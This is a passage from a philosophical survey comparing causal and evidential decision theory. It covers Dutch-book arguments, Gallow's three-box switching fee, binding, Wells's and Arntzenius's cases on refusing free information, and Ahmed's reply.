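However, the revised version drops a useful feature of the 2019 version, in which the bookmaker made the second offer whether or not the agent had taken the first bet. In the revised version, the second offer is only a chance to sell back a contract that the agent already holds. A box buyer who looks ahead knows that he would sell the contract for 10 cents, so he will not pay 20 cents for it. Pettigrew (2018) discusses a related objection to Dutch books in general, that the price an agent should pay for a bet depends on the expected utility of buying it, and so can differ from the price its credences suggest. Demski replies to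 another critic that if an agent can predict that it will always sell a bet back, it should not have bought it. A CDT agent with foresight can agree, since it would decline the first bet and avoid the loss.

The 2019 stipulation repairs the revised argument. Suppose the bookmaker will pay 10 cents at the moment of decision to anyone who takes the seller's side of the contract, whether or not they already own a contract. A buyer without one will accept, because under CDT he then expects the obligation to cost him nothing. Beforehand, he expects to lose 27.5 cents by accepting, since the obligation costs 37.5 cents on average and he receives only 10. If he buys the contract first, his two positions cancel and he loses only 10 cents. He buys it because he foresees the second bet, much as Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer. He would do better to refuse both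 bets, but he cannot commit himself to refusing the second.

With this repair, foresight no longer protects the agent. The remaining objection is a more general doubt about whether a loss counts against CDT if the agent could avoid it by binding itself, and this doubt applies equally to the Monday opt-out.

### Unlikely acts and accidents

The bookmaker's profit must be smaller than P(A) × |U(A) − V(A)|, the most the agent would pay for the contract. If the gap stays the same, this limit shrinks in proportion to the probability of the act. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, the gap for one-boxing grows as one-boxing becomes less likely, but the limit still falls to zero:

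| Probability that she one-boxes | Gap for one-boxing | Most she would pay for the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $720,000 | $72,000 |
| 1% | $792,000 | $7,920 |
| 0.1% | $799,200 | $799 |
| 0 | undefined | $0 |

When the probability of A is zero, the gap is undefined because a conditional expectation divides by that probability. One could define the missing value another way, but the contract would still be void in every case the agent considers possible. Paying the agent to accept the contract and then charging to remove it does not work either, since an agent that never does A has no reason to pay to remove a void contract.

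In a traditional Dutch book argument, any sure loss, however small, is a failure of rationality. Demski prefers a more lenient standard for agents with limited computing power, which can't avoid every small loss. By this standard, an agent can tolerate larger gaps for acts it rarely performs.

To ensure that every act has a positive probability, Demski has often assumed that the agent explores, meaning that it occasionally takes a random act to learn what happens. A critic in the discussion of the revised argument replied that exploration makes the contract a good purchase. The cosmic ray has the same effect and makes the arithmetic easy. If a ray strikes with probability one in a million and the contract on going right pays about 1,000 when it does, the contract is worth about 0.001. Suppose the agent buys it for 0.0004, intending to go left and sell it back for 0.0002. If the ray overrides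 this whole plan, the agent goes right without selling and collects about 1,000. Its average gain is then about 0.0008. The bookmaker makes a sure profit only if the agent sells the contract even when the ray strikes.

The same holds for an agent that explores by chance. It controls what it intends to do, but the contract's value comes from the occasions when something else happens. Even if the agent could decide in advance whether to sell on those occasions, it would keep the contract, because it treats random exploration as something it does not choose. Demski answers that CDT is a standard for judging all agents, so critics may object to the advice CDT gives an exploring agent even if the agent itself avoids the loss. But a causalist can describe the agent's options as attempts that sometimes fail, and CDT's advice then no longer leads to a sure loss. The causalist's objection seems to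 succeed against arguments that rely on exploration, but it doesn't affect the box buyer, whose probability of ½ comes from real uncertainty about what he will choose.

### An agent that knows what it will do

A CDT agent could also escape by knowing its own choice. If it knows its beliefs, its values and the rule it follows, it should be able to work out which act it will perform, and so assign that act probability 1 and every other act probability 0. The bookmaker then has nothing to sell, because the causal and evidential values differ only for acts that the agent is certain not to perform. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is sure she will two-box values two-boxing at $101,000 by either theory. The theories still disagree about the value of one-boxing, but she assigns it probability 0.

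Demski accepts that the argument does not apply to such an agent, but doubts that many agents are like this. An agent with limited computing power may not know the result of its own calculation until it finishes. Demski adds that a decision theory should give good advice to people who are unsure whether they will follow it, a principle that causalists use when they criticise EDT.

Certainty doesn't protect the box buyer, because none of his options is ratifiable, so he can be certain of his choice only if he expects to go against CDT. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* suggested that CDT might then never reach a decision, since an agent about to act would keep finding a reason to reconsider. This resembles Schwarz's view that the buyer should remain undecided. Remaining undecided avoids the bets only if the agent never acts. If something eventually settles the choice and the agent can't foresee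 how, each box has a positive probability and the bookmaker can sell the contract.

The argument is therefore strongest where CDT's advice is unstable. It doesn't give a settled two-boxer any reason to take one box.

### Whether CDT is wrong or the expectations should agree

Demski concludes that an agent's causal expectations should equal its conditional expectations, at least for acts it might perform. He does not conclude that EDT is the correct theory. On his view, an agent can still choose by CDT, but not with the expectations that most causalists use. If a follower of CDT thinks it might one-box, its causal expected value for one-boxing must equal the conditional value of $900,000, so it should take one box. This implies that causalists who hold the forecast fixed are wrong about what CDT should recommend.

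Experience alone may not make the two expectations agree. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers repeated plays of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and a possible $10 in the other. An agent who one-boxes and receives $10 can conclude that it would have received $11 by two-boxing. It never sees what the other choice would have paid, so it can hold this belief indefinitely. Demski regards this as a fault in how the agent learns, but mentions that a colleague, Sam Eisenstat, once defended the belief as reasonable if the agent suspects that the predictor rewards experiments.

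Demski does not simply adopt EDT because of a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge safely and 0 by staying put, but if it crosses because of a failure in its reasoning, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. If an agent that relies on its conditional expectations had a proof that crossing leads to disaster, it would cross only if its reasoning had failed, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. A theorem about self-reference turns this hypothetical argument into an actual proof that crossing is disastrous, so the agent stays put, although it could have crossed safely.

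An agent that keeps its causal expectations separate can avoid this. Suppose its causal and conditional expected values are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. A proof that crossing leads to disaster would lower the conditional value of crossing but need not lower the causal value, so the agent could still cross for a good reason. The reasoning that led to the proof then fails, there is no actual proof of disaster, and the two values continue to agree. No bookmaker can exploit the agent, because the values differ only in a hypothetical case that never arises.

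Demski therefore wants causal expectations that match conditional ones in practice without being calculated from them, but had not constructed a theory that guarantees this. By 2021 Demski had also given up forced exploration, because an agent that tries every act at random will eventually press a button that destroys the world. Demski prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Such an agent may never try an act that it considers too dangerous, and the two expectations can differ for those acts without the agent losing anything. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020), which uses a puzzle about repeated awakenings, suggests a reason to object to the difference even then. It traces CDT's losses to the influence that outcomes the agent knows to be impossible can have on its decision.

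## Three boxes and a fee for switching

Schwarz denied that CDT recommends buying a box, because none of the buyer's options is ratifiable. That reply fails in a case Gallow calls Utility Cycle, where CDT recommends paying for a trade no matter how sure the agent becomes of what she will do.

The agent must take one of three boxes, A, B and C. A predictor has already forecast which one she will take. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next box in the circle A → B → C → A, and put an invoice for $100 in the remaining one.

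| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box she takes, and however she decides, there is an 80% chance that he forecast that box and a 10% chance that he forecast each of the others. Each box is therefore worth $0 on average, conditional on her taking it, so an EDT agent is indifferent between them.

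For a CDT agent, let a, b and c be her credences that she will take A, B and C. Her credence that the predictor forecast A is 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c, which equals 0.1 + 0.7a because the three credences add up to 1. The same holds for B and C, so:

U(A) = −100(0.1 + 0.7b) + 100(0.1 + 0.7c) = 70(c − b)

U(B) = 70(a − c)

U(C) = 70(b − a)

With all three boxes on offer, the one that looks best depends on what she expects to do. If she is most inclined to take A and least inclined to take C, B looks best. With only two on offer, this dependence disappears. Suppose she can no longer take C, so that c is 0 and b is 1 − a. The predictor may still have forecast C by mistake. Then:

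U(A) = 70a − 70

U(B) = 70a

B is $70 better than A whatever a is. Taking B instead of A gains her $100 if the forecast was A or B and loses her $200 if it was C. The chance that it was C is 10% whichever of the two she takes, so her expected gain from taking B is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70. By the same reasoning, C is $70 better than B when A is unavailable, and A is $70 better than C when B is unavailable. Each box is worse than another in a two-way choice, so allowing her to take any of them from the full set appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an extra option can't make an impermissible choice permissible.

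### Paying for a box that was free

Now suppose the agent names a box and an assistant fetches it. The predictor forecasts which box she ends up with. She names A, and the assistant offers to bring B instead for $60. C is no longer available, and she knows this is the last offer. Keeping A is worth 70a − 70 to her and paying for B is worth 70a − 60, so she pays.

She could have had B for free a moment earlier. If she had named B, the assistant would have offered her C for $60, and if she had named C, the assistant would have offered her A for $60. She would have accepted either offer. Whichever box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, so she loses $60 on average. This is not a sure loss, because she still has a 10% chance of finishing $40 ahead, but in every state she finishes with $60 less than if she had got the same box for free.

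The predictor's accuracy can be lower than 80%. If his accuracy is r and he divides his mistakes evenly between the other two boxes, the next box looks better by 150r − 50 dollars, which is positive whenever r is above 1/3. If he is right 40% of the time, the assistant could charge anything below $10.

Warning the agent in advance does not help her avoid the fee, because she has to name a box and knows that she will pay to exchange whichever one she names. The box buyer who knew about a refund offer, by contrast, could avoid the fee by declining to buy.

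Gallow also describes a version in which she pays to change the order in which the boxes are offered. Suppose she must first accept or refuse A, and chooses between B and C if she refuses it. She would then take C, so refusing A amounts to taking C. Since A beats C, she takes A. If B is offered first instead, refusing it leads to a choice between A and C, and she would take A. Since B beats A, she takes B. Now suppose she can pay $60 at the outset to have B offered before A. She is in effect choosing between B for $60 and A for nothing, as she was with the assistant, so she pays. She could have had B for free by refusing A and then taking B.

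### How little of CDT the argument needs

Gallow's argument relies only on a principle called Minimal CDT, which covers choices between two options. If one option would look better by CDT's standard whichever of the two the agent were sure of choosing, she must choose it. The assistant's offer meets this condition:

| | Value of keeping A | Value of paying for B |
|---|---|---|
| Sure she will keep A | $0 | $10 |
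| Sure she will pay for B | −$70 | −$60 |

Paying is $10 better in both rows, so it is the only ratifiable option. A CDT agent who deliberates to equilibrium therefore still pays, as does one who picks the best equilibrium, since there is only one. An EDT agent keeps A because she expects $0 if she keeps it and −$60 if she pays.

Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce accept Minimal CDT, and so do several critics of standard CDT, including Spencer. Gallow also rejects standard CDT, and proposes a replacement in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. On that theory, the agent should be indifferent when all three boxes are available, whatever she expects to do. But the theory includes Minimal CDT, so it still implies that she should pay the assistant.

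With a perfect predictor, the argument for paying is as strong as the standard argument for two-boxing. Once the agent has named A, she can only end up with A or B, so the predictor must have forecast one of those. On either forecast B holds $100 more than A, and switching costs $60, so paying causally dominates keeping A. Dropping CDT's averaging but keeping causal dominance would save the box buyer, but it wouldn't help here. Yet the agent's two choices together are also dominated, because naming B and keeping it leaves her $60 better off in every state than naming A and paying to switch to B.

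### Whether the predictor gave her worse boxes

Gallow thinks causalists cannot blame poor opportunities for this loss the way they do in Newcomb's problem. Someone indifferent between A and B would refuse to pay and would break even in the long run in the same environment.

Schwarz disagrees and thinks the set-up does favour EDT agents, though less obviously than Newcomb's problem does. Suppose the predictor foresees both which box an agent will name and whether she will switch. If a CDT agent is going to name A, the predictor expects her to end up with B, so A holds the bill, B is empty and C holds $100. If an EDT agent is going to name A, the predictor expects her to keep it, so A is empty, B holds $100 and C holds the bill. Over many rounds, CDT agents would always name the box with the bill, while EDT agents would always name an empty one. The CDT agent is therefore already worse placed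 when the assistant makes the offer.

Schwarz concedes that CDT agents do not, strictly speaking, have worse options than EDT agents when they name a box. This seems a serious concession, because both agents start with one box holding $100, one empty box and one box holding a bill, whereas a typical two-boxer in Newcomb's problem has no way to get a million. The EDT agent also passes up a profit, the $40 she would have gained by switching. But the CDT agent pays $60 for an empty box she could have had for nothing, and the contents of the other boxes don't explain why she had to pay for it.

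### A tragedy of the commons within one person

Gallow accepts that CDT agents lose this money but denies that this shows they are irrational. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by grazing one more animal on a shared pasture, and together they ruin it, although none chose badly given what the others did. Gallow thinks an agent who cannot bind her later self is in a similar position, because her earlier and later selves face separate decisions and cannot coordinate them. Hedden's general thesis in *Time-Slice Rationality* would support this comparison. He argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person's selves at two times is not importantly different from that between two people.

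*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) is the source of the defence, and applies it to a case without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She wants as much apple as possible, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden of Eden, and God will expel her if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so if she is sure that taking a piece will not influence her later choices, she does better to take it. She therefore takes them all and is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that such an agent can be perfectly rational, and that she suffers because she cannot bind herself.

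Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons cannot arise among people who care only about the total good of the group. Herders overgraze because each wants a larger herd of their own. Throughout Utility Cycle, the agent's goal is to finish with as much money as possible.

Arntzenius and colleagues have an example that seems to refute this as a general claim. They replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one piece and care only about Eve's interests. Each adviser does best to take the piece, and together they get her expelled. But the example needs infinitely many advisers. If a finite group shares one goal and the same beliefs, and has finitely many options, some combination of choices is best, and no member would have a reason to depart from it if the others were following it. Schwarz's objection is therefore sound for ordinary groups. Utility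 Cycle has only two choices and one goal, so the loss must come from the predictor and how CDT treats his forecast.

### Whether a coin removes the problem

Gallow and Schwarz discussed the case in September 2021 in the comments on Schwarz's blog, assuming a perfect predictor. Schwarz replied that when the agent first has to name a box, she should stay undecided or, if she can, let a random device choose.

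Randomising works if the predictor cannot foresee the result, because the three forecasts are then equally likely whichever box she gets. Switching would gain her $100 on two of them and lose her $200 on the third, which averages to nothing before the fee, so she keeps her box. A CDT agent has a reason to use the device, unlike the man who declined to buy a coin toss from Ahmed's merchant. If she thinks the three forecasts equally likely, naming a box directly is worth −$60 to her, because she foresees that she will pay to exchange it, while randomising is worth $0, because she foresees that she will keep the box she gets. She would therefore pay almost $60 for the device.

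But Gallow's original case rules out such a device, since the predictor is 80% reliable however the agent arrives at her box. Schwarz agreed that if the predictor can foresee how the randomising or the indecision will end, the agent has to switch once she knows which box she has. At first he thought that she should keep her box if she had not yet learned which it was. She would then prefer to keep it while knowing that she would want to switch as soon as she learned which box it was, whichever it was.

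Schwarz suggested that his principles of dynamic consistency might not apply, because the agent learns which box she has between her two choices. Gallow had taken the principles to exclude only unexpected information, and an agent expects to learn what she has chosen. Schwarz liked this formulation but replied that the agent could not have foreseen the result of a random process. He admitted it was odd for this information to matter so much.

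His later post removes the oddity by having her switch even when she does not know which box she has. This is the better answer, because with a perfect predictor the next box always holds $100 more than hers, and she can work that out without knowing which box is hers. So the coin protects her only if the predictor cannot foresee how it will land.

In the same post, Schwarz says that an agent who expects to switch has no equilibrium when she names a box, which would make her first choice resemble the box buyer's on Tuesday. This appears to be a slip, because his figures for that choice count the contents of the box she gives up instead of the box she receives. On the corrected figures, an agent equally inclined towards all three boxes expects to lose $60 whichever one she names, so she has no reason to change her mind. She can therefore start in equilibrium and still pay the fee.

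### Whether the inability to bind is to blame

If the agent could choose a whole plan, she would not choose to switch, because every plan that includes switching is dominated. But she would still pay the fee if she could bind herself only on whether to switch. Schwarz considers an agent who makes that decision before she names a box. If the predictor expected her to keep her box, it will be empty and the next will hold $100. If he expected her to switch, her box will hold the $100 and the next will be empty. Switching gains $100 either way and costs $60, so under CDT she would commit to switching. To avoid the fee, she would have to settle both choices at once, for instance by naming A and binding herself to keep it.

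The defence relies on the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010) rejects this principle in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Meacham compares it to defending CDT in Death in Damascus on the grounds that the man would do better with a coin that Death could not foresee. He would, but that is a different problem from the one he faces. Similarly, an agent who would keep her $60 if she could bind herself still has to decide what to do when she can't.

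Meacham accepts the weaker principle that an agent's inability to bind her later self excuses a theory if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding. This does not excuse CDT in Utility Cycle, because an EDT agent keeps the first box she names and breaks even without any power over her later self. Gallow's defence therefore gives causalists a consistent way to accept the loss, but it does not show that the inability to bind causes the loss.

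Meacham argues that the defence also strengthens the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT. Evidentialists who could bind themselves would no longer do worse in the cases that causalists cite against them, but a two-boxer would still be poor if the predictor made his forecast before she was born. Gallow argues that causalists who excuse their own losses in this way must also give up Wells's argument against EDT, which relies on a sequence of choices that leaves evidentialists predictably poorer.

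## Evidential agents who lose money over information

Wells's argument against evidentialists relies on the fact that an EDT agent will sometimes pay not to learn something, even if the information is free, accurate and relevant to her choice. She pays because she foresees that, once informed, she would choose an act she now considers worse.

### Paying to keep Oliver quiet

Gallow illustrates this with a game show. An agent may take one of two boxes, L (for "less") or M (for "more"), and a predictor who is right 90% of the time has filled them according to his forecast:

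| | Forecast: L | Forecast: M |
|---|---|---|
| Take L | $100 | $0 |
| Take M | $110 | $10 |

This is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. M always holds $10 more than L, so CDT recommends M. EDT recommends L:

V(L) = 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $0 = $90

V(M) = 0.1 × $110 + 0.9 × $10 = $20

The agent is playing for a poor orphan called Oliver, who can see inside the boxes. The producers offer to let him tell her what the boxes hold. If she listens, she will take M, because once she knows the contents her choice is no longer evidence about them, and M has the extra $10. She can work this out in advance, so listening is worth $20 to her and refusing is worth $90. The producers then threaten to take $60 from Oliver if she refuses. Refusing is still worth $30, which is more than the $20 from listening, so she refuses and Oliver loses the $60.

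| | Forecast: L | Forecast: M |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to listen, take L | $40 | −$60 |
| Listen, take M | $110 | $10 |

The agent cares only about Oliver's welfare and knows that he would ask for M whatever he saw. In each state, Oliver ends up $70 worse off than if she had listened and taken the better box. Gallow concludes that V is a poor measure of how choiceworthy an option is.

An evidentialist can reply that orphans whose agents refuse to listen receive $30 on average, while those whose agents listen receive $20. The $70 difference appears only if one holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as causalists do in Newcomb's problem. This reply is a fair defence of taking L, but a weaker one of paying the $60. At the outset, listening to Oliver and then taking L anyway would be worth $90 and require no payment. The agent pays because she knows she would not follow through on that plan.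 If she could not avoid hearing Oliver, she would pay almost $70 to be able to bind herself to L.

A CDT agent would pay for that power only before the forecast, whereas the EDT agent will pay after the boxes are full.

### Why free information can look harmful

Ordinary decision theory has a theorem, usually credited to I. J. Good, that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a later choice. At worst, the evidence leaves the agent's choice unchanged. The theorem assumes that the agent now values each option at the average of the values she expects to assign it after learning the evidence, and EDT violates this assumption.

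Arntzenius shows how in *No Regrets*. Let E stand for the things an agent might learn. Her credence in a state must equal the average of her possible later credences:

P(K) = Σ P(E) · P(K | E)

But no such rule holds for the conditional credences that EDT uses. P(K | A) can differ from Σ P(E) · P(K | A and E). In Oliver's case, the agent's credence that the predictor forecast L is 0.9 conditional on taking L, and 0.1 conditional on taking M. After Oliver speaks, both conditional credences will be 1 or both will be 0, so each will on average equal p, her present unconditional credence in that forecast. The difference between 0.9 and 0.1 was her whole reason for preferring L, and it is certain to disappear. CDT uses only p, so a CDT agent does not expect Oliver's news to change her valuations on average.

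Arntzenius turns this into an objection. Suppose an agent's friend, who shares her initial beliefs and goals, learns something more and may advise her but not reveal the information. Arntzenius thinks she should surely follow the advice, and that she should trust her better-informed future self in the same way. He concludes that a rational agent should never foresee that new evidence will, on average, change how desirable she finds an option, a requirement he calls Weak Desire Reflection.

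An evidentialist has to reject the requirement, and she can defend doing so. A friend who would recommend M whatever he saw gives her no information by recommending it, and people who take that advice usually leave with $10. But rejecting the requirement commits her to distrusting a later self who has the same goals, is just as rational by her own theory, and knows more.

Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem, called Viewcomb, in which the agent looks inside the opaque box before choosing unless she pays a fee. With a 90% predictor, an EDT agent will pay up to $799,000 not to look, which is the difference between the expected payoffs of one-boxing ($900,000) and two-boxing ($101,000). If the fee is lower than that, she still ends up richer on average than a causalist, who looks and takes both boxes. Wells therefore doesn't use Viewcomb to argue that EDT makes people poor. An agent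 who looked for free and still took only the opaque box would do better than both, but Wells calls such an agent insane.

### When both boxes are transparent

Wells's insane agent does best in another variant, where both boxes are transparent and nobody can avoid seeing the contents. The predictor leaves the million for people he expects to take only the larger box, even though they can see the $1,000 beside it. Once an agent sees the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking everything. Followers of both theories nearly always find the larger box empty and leave with $1,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 behind nearly always see a million and take it.

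Arntzenius takes the case to show that wealth is a poor test of rationality, since everyone can foresee that the predictor will reward foolish behaviour. Ahmed replies, as Schwarz reports it, that a return counts as foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it from her own evidence when she chooses. Someone who sees an empty box cannot foresee a million from either choice. With this restriction, the argument from riches does not support taking one box here, but evidentialists can still use it in the original problem. Advocates of functional decision theory, which recommends taking one box even when both are transparent, reject the restriction. They treat the person who sees a million and the person who sees an empty box as facing the same problem.

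How much an EDT agent values a commitment to take only the larger box depends on whether she has seen what is in the boxes. Suppose the boxes are already full or empty, she has not yet looked, and someone offers to bind her to that choice. If the predictor is 90% accurate about what she ends up doing, she will pay up to $799,000 for this. A CDT agent will pay nothing, because the contents are settled. Once the EDT agent sees the contents, she too considers the commitment worthless.

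Wells regards this as a separate problem for EDT, which here recommends that an agent ensure she will not follow EDT. Such a precaution can make sense if an agent expects to become irrational, forget something or acquire different values, but none of these applies to an agent who is about to look into a box. The objection is serious, but causalists cannot easily press it, because the box buyer, who also expected to stay rational, would have bound himself on Monday against following CDT.

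### Betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox

In the transparent case the two theories do equally badly. Arntzenius also looked for a case in which CDT's followers do better than EDT's, and proposed a series of bets on baseball games. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, the agent must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
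| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | −$0.70 |

Without further information, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend betting on the Yankees. But just before the agent bets, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose.

If he says that she will win, EDT values a bet on the Yankees at $1 and a bet on the Red Sox at $2. If he says that she will lose, EDT values them at −$2 and −$1. The Red Sox bet looks $1 better in both cases, so an EDT agent always makes it and loses an average of 70 cents per game. Arntzenius's CDT agent still gives the Yankees a 90% chance of winning, because the announcement alone is no evidence about which team will win. The CDT agent therefore bets on the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents per game.

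One of two objections that Ahmed and Price (2011) make in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* is that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on Michael Dummett's discussion of when a person can coherently believe in backward causation. The example does seem strained, because an agent who trusts the announcement that she will win must think that the Red Sox will win if she backs them and that the Yankees will win if she backs them.

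Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of bets. The 70-cent loss combines bets placed after good announcements with bets placed after bad ones, but the agent knows which announcement she has heard. Wells explains that among people who hear that they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among people who hear that they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. The EDT agent is poorer overall because she hears bad news before 90% of her bets, while someone who always backs the Yankees hears it before 10%.

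Schwarz objects, as in Newcomb's problem, that grouping choices by the agent's information assumes EDT. But grouping all of an agent's bets together is not neutral either, so the example does not help settle the dispute.

Wells finds a further difficulty, which concerns the CDT agent. Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that he has no beliefs about which bet he will make. Suppose that he does have such beliefs, and let y be his credence that he will back the Yankees. If he hears that he will lose, he must think that the Yankees will win only if he backs the Red Sox, so his credence in a Yankees win is 1 − y. Then:

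U(Yankees) = (1 − y) × $1 − y × $2 = $1 − $3y

U(Red Sox) = −(1 − y) × $1 + y × $2 = $3y − $1

If he is sure he will back the Yankees, that bet is worth −$2 to him and the other is worth $2. The choice is unstable, as in Death in Damascus, with an equilibrium at y = ⅓. A self-aware CDT agent therefore can't expect to back the Yankees every time, and Wells argues that he would pay a small fee to silence the predictor before the series began. The EDT agent would also pay, up to $1.40 a game. Both would then back the Yankees and end up equally rich.

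### Wells's coin toss and light

Wells designed another problem to avoid this instability and give both agents equal opportunities. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000 in a box. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, and she gets the contents either way. On average, taking the box for free gains $1,000 and buying it loses $2,000.

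After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it and sets a light:

| | Forecast: take for free | Forecast: buy |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | On | On or off, by a fair coin |
| Invoice in the box | On or off, by a fair coin | Off |

The agent will see the light before she decides about the box, unless she pays $2,000 not to see it.

Assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and the agent buys, he must have forecast this, and the box must hold the check, because an invoice would have meant that the light was off. Buying is therefore worth $3,000 under EDT. If she takes the box for free, the light would have been on for certain with a check and half the time with an invoice, so the chance of a check is ⅔:

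V(free | on) = ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

She buys. If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it must hold the invoice, which is worth −$4,000. If she buys it, the chance of a check is ⅓:

V(buy | off) = ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667

She buys again, so before seeing the light she expects that seeing it will lead her to buy, which is worth −$2,000. Paying the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing it and then taking the box for free is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so she pays. A CDT agent takes the box for free whatever the light shows, because buying it costs $3,000 and does not change what is inside. He looks, pays nothing and gains $1,000 on average.

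Half the time, the EDT agent finds a check and finishes with $4,000, so she doesn't face a sure loss. But in every state she ends up with $2,000 less than if she had looked and then taken the box for free.

The predictor has to be very accurate for this to work. At a price of $3,000, the EDT agent buys the box only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 97%. Wells's own calculations use 99%. With a 90% accurate predictor, the agent would buy the box only for less than about $2,380.

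Wells argues that the CDT agent's greater wealth can't be due to luckier circumstances. The coin is fair and lands before the predictor does anything, so each agent finds a check half the time. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor favours one-boxers. Wells therefore accepts an argument from riches against EDT but rejects the one against CDT.

It may seem strange that buying can be better news whichever way the light turns out and worse news before anyone looks. The explanation is that buyers and non-buyers see the light on at different rates:

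| Agents who look at the light | Light is on | Check when on | Check when off | Check overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who then buy | 25% | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Those who then take it for free | 75% | 67% | 0% | 50% |

Buyers have a better chance of a check under either light, but they see the less promising light three times as often, and the two effects cancel exactly. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and the baseball bets have the same structure.

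### Ahmed's reply

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which EDT's followers end up poorer than CDT's despite having the same opportunities. He holds that Wells's example can generate four decision problems, and that in each, EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's, though they typically have better opportunities.

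One natural way to get this result is to separate the choices by what the agent knows when she makes them. With a perfect predictor, the average returns are:

| What the agent knows | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| She hasn't seen the light, and would buy if she did | Pays the fee: −$1,000 | Pays the fee: −$1,000 |
| She hasn't seen the light, and would take the box for free if she did | Looks: $1,000 | Looks: $1,000 |
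| The light is on | Buys: $3,000 | Takes it for free: $2,667 |
| The light is off | Buys: −$3,667 | Takes it for free: −$4,000 |

The first two rows give equal results because, given what the agent will do afterwards, CDT and EDT recommend the same choice about whether to look. A CDT agent who knew that she would use EDT at the second stage would also pay the $2,000. In the last two rows, the EDT agent does $333 better on average because her box is more likely to hold a check. Wells's EDT agent is in the situation in the first row and his CDT agent is in the one in the second, so on Ahmed's view they face different problems.

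Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, summarises Ahmed's complaint as being that the two agents have different evidence about what they will do later. He doubts that an evidentialist can consistently make this complaint. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows that she follows CDT thinks the opaque box is empty, and one who knows that she follows EDT thinks it is full. If a difference like this undermines Wells's comparison, it also undermines the comparison that evidentialists use against two-boxers. Weatherson has constructed a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint.

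Ahmed also claims to reverse Wells's result with a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities to make money as followers of EDT but end up with less.

If agents must have the same information to count as facing the same problem, Ahmed's reply works against the claim that EDT's followers do worse than CDT's in the same problem. It does less to explain the $2,000. The EDT agent could have kept that money, whatever causalists would have done, since by her own initial calculation looking and then taking the box for free is worth $1,000. She pays to protect herself from a later choice that EDT will recommend, much as the box buyer paid 20 cents on Monday to protect himself from CDT.

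An evidentialist can excuse this as Gallow excuses the fee for switching boxes, by saying that the agent would have kept her money if she could have bound herself. She would pay up to $2,000 to ensure that she would look and then take the box for free. Wells, following Meacham, rejects this excuse because the CDT agent cannot bind himself either, yet pays nothing.

### CDT can refuse free evidence too

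Causal decision theorists can also avoid information. CDT never assigns a negative value to free evidence as long as the act of gathering it is not itself evidence about the states. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) uses a simplified version of a case of Patrick Maher's to examine what happens when the act is such evidence.

A psychologist called Finkelstein has put a quarter in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. She wins 50 cents if it is and loses $1 if it isn't, so the bet is worthwhile if her credence in heads is above ⅔. She may look in the white box first. Finkelstein has predicted whether she will look, and if he expected her to, he left the coin in the black box heads up.

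Suppose that he left it tails up if he expected her not to look, and that his predictions are right 90% of the time. An agent who is equally inclined to look and not to look has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Once she has looked, her own act will count as evidence, and her credence will rise to 0.9 on average. Let it be 0.95 if the white box's coin shows heads and 0.85 if it shows tails. She will bet in either case. But when she decides whether to look, CDT tells her to ignore what looking would indicate about the black box. As she sees it, looking will make her take a bet that has only an even chance of winning:

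U(look) = 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25

Not looking and not betting is worth $0, so she refuses to look. If she had to pay 20 cents to avoid looking, she would pay, and would certainly end up 20 cents poorer than if she had looked and declined the bet. An EDT agent would look, because under EDT looking is worth 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.35.

In Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's own example with a 90% predictor, looking has a value of −0.777, where winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −2. That value depends on later credences that average 0.6 when they should average 0.9, but the figures above support the same conclusion.

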